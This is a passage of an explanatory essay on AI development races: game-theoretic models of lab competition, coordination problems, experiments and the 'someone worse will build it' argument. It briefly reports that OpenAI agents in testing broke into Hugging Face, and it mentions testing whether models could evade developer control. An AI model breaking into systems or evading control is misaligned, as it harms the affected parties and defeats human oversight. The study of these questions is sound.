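The difference arises because a lab deciding alone requires a larger reduction in danger before it will wait. Gan measures danger as a running total of each month's risk. Labs deciding together would accept another month's delay if it removed at least 0.25 per cent of danger, because they lose 0.25 per cent by getting their money a month later. A lab deciding alone loses another 2.5 per cent by falling behind its competitors, for a total of 2.75 per cent. It also bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it would wait only if the delay removed at least three times that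 total, or about 8.3 per cent of danger.

| | Danger that a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

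The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the total fall to the level under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total fall. Neither order is more correct, because the externality triples the effect of the contest, so Gan reports the average, 65 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share is 44 per cent, and the externality accounts for the larger share.

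Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Gan acknowledges that this partly builds in the contest's large role. The model still shows that if labs move this fast despite so much danger, impatience and the externality cannot be the only reasons.

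Other assumptions give quite different results. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs would devote 8 per cent of their computing power to capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If racing carried less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, impatience and the externality alone would make labs devote more than half their computing power to capabilities, and Gan's method would attribute nothing to the contest. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule would not slow them.

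### Does safety cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms fund safety and speed from the same budget. LeCun's point about customers is an objection to both assumptions. He is right about faults that customers notice, and a race gives a company no reason to stop fixing them.

Other safety work has less commercial value. Testing whether a model could evade its developer's control takes time, and customers may never notice the result. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, it gave its competitors more time to catch up. The models of competition apply to this kind of work, and their predictions are too pessimistic if much of the work that prevents catastrophes also helps sell products.

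How much speed a developer gains by cutting safety matters too. In the simplest possible race, whoever spends more on capabilities is certain to win, so spending a dollar more than a rival is worth the whole prize. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, argues that unrealistic assumptions in models like this produce the race to the bottom, and derives a more general condition. If the rivals are equally safe, a developer gains by cutting safety only if

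(proportional rise in its chance of winning) × e > (proportional fall in its safety).

A lab might have a one-in-three chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance that its AI will be safe. It could save time by cutting that safety by a tenth, to 81 per cent. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the lab benefits from the cut if its chance of winning rises above 37 per cent. If losing is only 40 per cent as bad, its chance of winning would have to rise above 42 per cent. We would need empirical evidence, which these models don't provide, to know whether real labs have so much to gain from cutting safety.

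Requiring labs to spend more on safety would help, but they would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab in Gan's model had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing labs would take more computing power away from their customers and raise the share they spend on capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. Labs also respond to better safety techniques by going faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

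A developer that is far ahead can be both fast and careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could make AI as safe as the government wanted, because that developer could win the race and still have resources left for safety. Making computing power cheaper for everyone could make AI less safe if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

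Few people expect one lab to have a large lead soon. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two competitors are only a month behind the leading company at the start of 2027. In Armstrong's model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a team with a very small lead takes almost no safety precautions.

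Some evidence comes from real companies, but it is hard to interpret. Tan points out that OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI safe, in May 2024 after the team's leaders resigned. One would expect this of a company in a race, but two years later OpenAI delayed Astra, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. Neither decision shows how much OpenAI would spend on safety if it had no competitors.

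### Is there a finish line?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue that AI isn't a race because there is no prize for arriving first. The moon landing clearly ended the space race, but they say AI has no such moment, so whoever is ahead will have to keep competing. They mainly dispute the US government's belief that it is in a race with China, but much of their argument applies to companies too.

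They also argue that a lead does not last, because knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges. Customers can also easily switch to whichever model is better or cheaper.

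Leaders in some technologies have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances spread through published papers, public access to the models and researchers who change jobs, while those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

Gan's model supports part of this argument. If all three labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real leaks take time, and with Gan's figures, a four-month lead like OpenAI's over DeepSeek multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.35. A race can therefore continue without a finish line, as long as being a few months ahead brings in more customers.

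The strongest reply to Arbel and Tokson is that recursive self-improvement, the aim of OpenAI's research, could make a lab's lead grow until nobody could catch up. Each AI would build a successor that was better at AI research.

Arbel and Tokson answer that a lasting lead would require exponential growth. They expect diminishing returns instead, because chips, factories and electricity would limit growth. They also think competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

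Even if AI progress speeds up, a small lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something permanent, such as disabling its rivals' computers or taking control of the chip supply. In Gan's model, the last half of the progress takes only three of the 18 months, so by then a lab that is a month behind is far behind in capability. But it still reaches the end only a month after the leader. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about countries, arguing that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other side, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. The disagreement about the finish line is over whether AI could give anyone that power. If the AI is unsafe, someone or something other than the leader may end up with that power.

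Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, the race may continue, because developers act on how valuable they believe the prize is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues need to assume only that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each side sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Persuading developers that coming second is survivable would reduce the risk. In Armstrong's model with three teams, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 33 per cent if the teams see losing as half as bad as a disaster instead of equally bad.

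## Why developers who all want to slow down may not manage it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would call for a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. In September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

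If these leaders mean what they say, they take the danger seriously. That may not be enough to make them slow down, just as it didn't stop the boat owners on the lake from fishing hard.

Axios described the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is a lab's best choice whatever its rival does. But a lab might also refuse to slow down alone in a stag hunt, where slowing down is the best choice as long as the rival slows down too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, and will settle for one if he doubts that the other will stay at his post. The two games need different remedies, but a lab's refusal to slow down alone doesn't show which one it is in.

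### The same danger in two games

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to race to AGI or stay out. The chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if one lab races and 35 per cent if both do. Each lab loses 300 if there is a catastrophe, whether or not it raced. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that raced alone gets the prize, and if both raced, each has an equal chance of getting it. If neither races, both get 0.

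If the prize is worth 100, a lab that races alone expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If both race, each expects 0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 300 = −72.5. A lab that stays out while its rival races has no chance of the prize and expects −0.3 × 300 = −90.

| Prize of 100: what one lab can expect | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0 | −90 |
| It races | −20 | −72.5 |

Each lab should do what its rival does, whether that is racing or staying out. This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both labs stay out and one where both race. A lab should stay out if it thinks its rival is less than about 53 per cent likely to race.

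Now raise the prize to 150 and leave everything else alone.

| Prize of 150: what one lab can expect | Rival stays out | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 0 | −90 |
| It races | 15 | −56.25 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Racing has the higher payoff in both columns, so both labs race and each gets −56.25, though each would have got 0 if both had stayed out. With these risks, the game is a stag hunt for prizes between about 46 and 129 and a prisoner's dilemma for prizes between about 129 and 323. Above 323, the labs would rather both race than both stay out, and only outsiders would want them to stop.

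In the stag hunt, assurance is enough. If each lab could check that the other had stopped, neither would have a reason to start again, and nobody would have to punish anyone. Assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that knows its rival has stopped can expect 15 from racing alone. Somebody has to change the payoffs instead. If a lab had to pay 34 in advance to race, it would stay out whatever its rival did. A charge of 20 would make racing alone unprofitable, but racing would still be the better reply to a rival that raced, so the labs would be in a stag hunt and would still need assurance. A windfall clause that took a third of the prize of 150 would have the same effect as the charge of 20, as long as the labs put no value on the money they gave away.

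The size of the loss the labs fear also changes the game. With a prize of 150, they are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each would lose less than 350 in a catastrophe. Between 350 and 975 they are in a stag hunt, and above 975 neither races. This partly supports Shah's point about extinction. But a lab will stay out while its rival races only if the loss is very large, because its own entry adds just five percentage points to the risk. If a second racer added 15 points, neither lab would race once the loss passed 350. Whether labs race therefore depends a good deal on how much danger each thinks it adds to what its rivals are already creating.

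### Which game are the labs in?

Researchers disagree about this, mostly in work on rival countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces the dispute. Early models described a race to the bottom. Later writers, including Katzke and Futerman, argued that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, because racing raises the risk of both war between great powers and loss of control over AI. In the paper's own model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and the costs of winning can exceed the benefits.

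*Against racing to AGI* sets out the payoffs that people who favour racing seem to have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma. It disputes these payoffs, arguing that the prize may be smaller than it looks, that racing makes disasters more likely, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. A smaller prize would change the payoffs from those in the second table to those in the first.

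Lab leaders' statements cannot settle the question. In both tables, each lab would rather nobody raced than everybody did, so a leader could honestly call mutual restraint "better for the world" in either game. Hassabis went further and said what he would do if the others stopped, and his answer is the one a lab would give in a stag hunt. But in both tables a lab also gains when its rival stays out, whatever the lab itself plans to do. A lab that intended to race would therefore have the same reason as a sincere one to say it would pause if others did.

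*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, mentions "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down by itself, which again fits both games. One signatory's reason fits a stag hunt better. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote on the statement's page that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where each side needs to be confident that the other will cooperate, but it would do little for two labs in a prisoner's dilemma.

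A lab could also try to create confidence by pausing first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its capabilities research, defines the pause to suit its own organisation, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If the others do not follow, it resumes. In the first table, staying out for good against a racing rival leaves a lab 17.5 worse off than racing would. A short pause would lose it only part of that and might convince the rival that the risk of being left behind is small. In the second table, the rival would just benefit from the head start. Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do.

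### Firms that can change their minds

Each lab in the tables decides once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances more slowly than a firm at full speed, and its progress sets a rising threshold below which AI is harmless. AI above the threshold may at any moment cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and it stays dangerous until safety research catches up, even if development has stopped. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's AI. The firms are pacing when both stay level with the threshold, and so advance at the speed of safety research.

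Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 40 per cent, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the yearly risk is the same however far AI is above the threshold. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 per cent a year if both race (50 minus 40) and by 5 per cent if both pace (25 minus 20), so racing together adds 5 percentage points to each firm's yearly growth.

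If the risk is below 5 per cent a year, both firms consider that gain worth the danger, and they will not pace permanently. If the risk is between 5 and 25 per cent, both firms would rather pace, but there are two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. Racing can persist because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to an equally advanced rival, while the danger grows just as fast.

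Above 25 per cent, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself. By slowing from full speed to half speed, it gives up 25 of the 50 points of growth that full speed brings. When the risk it avoids is larger than that, it slows down even if its rival keeps going.

In general, if g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α (alpha) is what a firm's own progress adds to its profits and β (beta) is what its rival's progress takes away, the two boundaries are

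(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. In the example, if the research moved at four-fifths of full speed instead of half, they would fall from 5 and 25 per cent to 2 and 10 per cent.

The middle range is a stag hunt, even though each firm's progress comes largely at the other's expense. A firm that broke away would gain a great deal if its rival kept pacing. But the rival sees the move at once and starts racing too, so the firm gets almost no lead and both end up stuck in a race they like less than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of this response can keep both firms pacing permanently whenever each prefers pacing to racing together. The situation would be a prisoner's dilemma if each firm chose only once, but it can become a problem of trust when firms choose repeatedly and see each other's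 choices.

The lowest range is worrying for everybody else because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. In the example, they consider a 4 per cent yearly risk of disaster worth taking. They do not want to slow down, so no assurance from a rival would make them do it. If the disaster would also kill a large number of people, the remaining problem is the externality, since the firms do not count those deaths.

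### Models that rivals cannot see

All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. But AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn of each other's progress only after a fixed delay. The delay lets a firm that has promised to pace race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has built a lead that the rival cannot close.

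The table applies their formula to the example above, with future profits discounted at 15 per cent a year. It shows how long the delay can be before secret racing pays better than keeping the promise.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay at which both firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 6% | 6 months |
| 7.5% | 14 months |
| 10% | 28 months |

Restraint is most likely to break down when the danger is only just large enough to make the firms want restraint. It also depends on how much of one firm's gain is the other's loss. If full speed raised a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and lowered its rival's by only 10 per cent, both firms would keep pacing at a 7.5 per cent risk with a delay of up to six years.

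A firm can therefore gain by arranging to reveal its own secrets, as long as its rival does too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator inside the company to track its unreleased models. They say METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies the risks of advanced AI, could do this.

In their model, a hidden system can do no harm before its release. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. A lab that raced in secret could therefore endanger everyone before its rivals knew they had anything to respond to. The lab would also put itself at risk sooner, which might make secret racing a little less tempting than the table implies.

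### Can knowing more about a rival make things worse?

Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, when two teams consider losing as bad as a disaster and neither knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead. The capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, which differ by a third on average, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

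The two models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and never see what the others chose. A leader that learns a rival is close can use that news only to work out how many precautions it must drop to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a leader can offer to be careful for as long as its rival is. A close rival can even make that leader more willing to wait, since the leader has less of an advantage to give up.

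Knowing what a rival is doing should therefore help more than knowing how strong it is. An inspector could in principle report that a lab has slowed down without revealing how good its models are. Fudenberg and Koh's evaluator would report on the models themselves, and a lab that did not expect its rivals to hold back might react to the report as Armstrong's teams do.

Even information about what rivals are doing can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. News of a stop arrives late, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. Firms that trust each other very little race until disaster strikes, while two rational firms that trust each other a great deal are very unlikely to race forever.

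At intermediate levels of trust, firms may either stop at once or race to disaster, and learning somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse. A firm that expects to learn this soon can wait for the news instead of stopping first. Its rival can reason the same way, so the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears. It returns only when news travels so fast that if one firm stops, its rival will follow almost immediately.

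### A race in the laboratory

These results depend on firms calculating well and expecting their rivals to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually behave. Participants recruited online each played the head of a company in a technological race against one other participant. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

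In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

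The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They had expected players to be more cautious at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. A player's general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved, so the difference does not confirm a preregistered prediction.

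The rules of the game may help to explain why the maximum risk had so little effect. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Unsafe play was therefore slightly better for both players together in the 10 per cent group and much worse in the others. But a single unsafe move against an opponent who always chose Safe was enough to win the whole prize. A player who hoped to win that way had little reason to care which group he was in, because in a nine-round race the move carried a 7 per cent chance of a setback when the maximum was 60 per cent and a 10 per cent chance when it was 90 per cent.

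Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one of their main analyses, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied a player's odds of making an unsafe move in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Part of this effect may arise because some pairs played more recklessly than others throughout. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for such differences, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

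The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than others, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind tended to choose it less often than others. The experiment gives only slight support to the plausible idea that a lab which falls behind will cut corners.

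The risk was also private, so a setback hurt only the player who had taken the chances. That makes the experiment a poor model of a race in which one lab's mistake could kill everyone. It is still relevant to the self-interest argument, because the players carried all the risk of their own choices and chose Unsafe more than half the time. With only a few pounds at stake, though, some of them may have enjoyed the gamble.

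The main result of *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the theoretical model on which the experiment draws, is the same whether or not the setback is shared. In that model, players copy whichever strategy is earning most. If unsafe players move one and a half times as fast and the prize is close, unsafe play is better for everyone when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, safe play spreads without any help. Between those levels, everyone would do better if all played safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. A rule to enforce safety would help only in this middle range. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports less unsafe play in later simulations of the same game when some competitors had many more rivals than others.

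Such models predict people's behaviour poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the evolutionary model in Fernández Domingos and Han's paper. At its reference setting, the model predicts unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 per cent at low, moderate and high risk. The participants' rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. They were less reckless than predicted when risk was low or moderate, and far less careful when it was high.

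Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but it did not play like the human group. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, and people showed all eleven while Claude Opus 5 showed two.

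Such figures may not measure caution. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game through a different story. Anyone who uses language models to simulate how labs would behave in a race should first check that the models understand the game.

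### When one disaster hits everyone

Climate change researchers have run experiments in which the players do share the disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the original one in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Six people each start with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of a disaster that takes it all.

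If every player pays a fair share of €20, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. The target is therefore clearly worth reaching only at 90 per cent. At that level the game is a stag hunt, in which paying makes sense only for a player who trusts the other five to pay, because the money is wasted if the group misses the target.

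When the risk was 90 per cent, about half the groups reached the target. People paid more when the risk was high, but most groups still failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, the majority missed the target by a small margin, so they had spent money on preventing the disaster and still faced it.

Talking seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game with groups of three, seven and eleven people. Some groups could exchange very simple messages about how they felt and what they expected, and this was enough to reverse the inaction. One would hope for this result in a stag hunt, where people already want to cooperate and mainly need to hear that the others do too.

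The players in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay to avoid disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg report that when people know where the dangerous threshold lies, fear of crossing it makes collective action "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does little harm to cooperation, but when people don't know where the threshold lies, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapses.

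Suppose ten players must together pay 100 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50. If the other nine have paid 10 each, the tenth can avoid losing 50 by paying the last 10, so she pays. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". She still pays if the disaster is equally likely to cost her 25 or 75, because her expected loss is still 50.

Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. No single payment is decisive any more. Within that range, each unit a player adds lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.5 to her, but the unit costs her 1, so she pays nothing, although it would be worth 5 to the ten players together. If the range spanned less than 50, each unit would be worth more to her than it costs, and she would pay again.

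Cooperation should therefore succeed or fail fairly suddenly as uncertainty crosses a dividing line. Barrett and Dannenberg tested that prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around the line. Promises did not make up for the uncertainty. In experiments of this kind, groups that knew the threshold paid roughly what they had pledged, while groups that did not know it pledged less than they had proposed and then paid even less. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that an uncertain threshold is still better than none, since people hold back more when they know a threshold exists than when they expect damage to increase only gradually.

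Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a sharp threshold at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which makes pacing look easier than it would be for real labs. Shah's hope that good evidence of danger would make a worldwide pause possible fits the experiments well, but the evidence would have to show roughly where the danger begins. Proof that a catastrophe would be terrible would not be enough, because a lab could accept it and still believe that one more model was safe.

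## The argument that someone worse will build it otherwise

A lab may believe that its next model is dangerous and build it anyway, because it expects a less careful rival to build one if it holds back. In models of an AI race, labs hurry to win something for themselves, but people who make this argument may conclude that building the technology is the responsible thing to do without wanting anything for themselves.

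*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, sums up the reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will". It is often called the replaceability argument, because it turns on what a replacement would do. In full, it makes four claims:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
3. Being among the leaders lets us improve the outcome.
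4. Our taking part does not make everyone else go faster.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to build carefully and succeed commercially so that AI companies would compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

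Elon Musk's version is more fatalistic. After years of warning about AI, he founded an AI company, xAI. In June 2025 he said that AI development was happening whether or not he took part, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him at length. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

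Some staff describe the same reasoning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, replied in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements.

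### Would somebody else build it?

If a single lab stopped, others would usually carry on. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes how quickly competitors matched OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Researchers at Huawei released a model of similar size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and within another six months about six developers had one. But these developers knew that GPT-3 worked, so we can't infer from their speed how soon anyone would have built such a model if OpenAI had not.

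The claim can also be true of each lab but false of all of them together. If only three labs could build a dangerous system, each could correctly say that the other two would continue if it stopped, but if all three stopped, nobody would build the system.

Governments can stop companies too. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Taking a finished model off the market is easier than stopping everyone from training one, but because governments can intervene, the claim that "it will happen anyway" is partly a prediction about politics.

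Someone who thinks disaster is inevitable may also stop trying to prevent it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an engineer who expects everyone to die whatever she does, and decides she might as well have the salary and the interesting work in the meantime. According to the website, this explains only a small part of what the labs do. Tan cites the economists Growiec and Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

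### The American version about China

The US government applies the argument to countries. On 8 September 2026, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of an AI pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Bessent made two claims, one about what China would do and one about how bad it would be for China to win. A hypothetical example shows how much his argument depends on the second. Suppose an American success has a value of 1 and a catastrophe has a value of 0, and that if the United States paused, China would certainly build the AI, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

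- If a Chinese success is worth 0.9 to the United States, pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The United States should go ahead only if its own risk of causing a catastrophe is below 19 per cent.
- If a Chinese success is worth 0.1, pausing is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the United States should go ahead at any risk below 91 per cent.

If Bessent meant "nothing else matters" literally, his position is close to the second case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

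The highest acceptable risk also depends on whether China would pause if the United States did. If there is an even chance that it would, and a joint pause is worth 0.8, then even in the second case pausing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.445, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 91 to about 55 per cent.

Nobody has tested whether China would pause. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the claim that China would otherwise build it first made little sense given China's public position in mid-2025, and that anyone who thought it terrible either to build it or to let China build it would at least suggest a treaty. Neither a government's public position nor an adversary's prediction is strong evidence of what that government would do. In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", in which the two governments will compare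 ways of testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

People can also fear a rival more than the evidence warrants. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the people who started OpenAI did not give China as their reason. That casts some doubt on their motives, but the argument about China can still be correct even if they adopted it late.

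### More careful than whom?

The argument requires only that a lab be more careful than whoever would replace it. Several labs can truthfully claim this, although only one can be the most careful.

Suppose three labs are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if lab A builds it, 20 per cent if lab B does and 30 per cent if lab C does, so the overall risk is 20 per cent. If one lab dropped out, the other two would each have a 50 per cent chance of building it first.

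| Who leaves | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Lab A | 25% |
| Lab B | 20% |
| Lab C | 15% |

Labs A and B can both truthfully say that a worse lab is in the race. But B's presence makes no difference, because if B left, A would be as likely as C to win in its place. The right comparison is between a lab and the average of the labs that would take over if it left, and not every lab can be better than that average.

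Even A helps only if its presence doesn't make the others less careful. The risk would be 25 per cent without A and is 20 per cent with it, so the benefit of A taking part disappears if the extra competition adds five percentage points to each lab's risk. To justify taking part, A needs to know how careful its rivals are and how they react to it, and it can observe neither very well. C could easily believe that it was in A's position, especially if the belief suited it.

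### Careful newcomers and the speed of the race

Several leading labs began with a founder's worry about AI. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI, criticising its lack of focus on safety, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, went on to found xAI, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence. Each of these companies became another competitor rather than replacing the one its founders were worried about.

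In Gan's model, adding competitors to a race makes catastrophe more likely. When two labs race, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three labs the figures are 50 and 75 per cent, and with four they are 95 and 81 per cent. The risk rises only because the labs move faster, since Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. He also assumes that all the labs are equally careful, so the model excludes the possibility that a newcomer could offset the added risk by being safer than the others.

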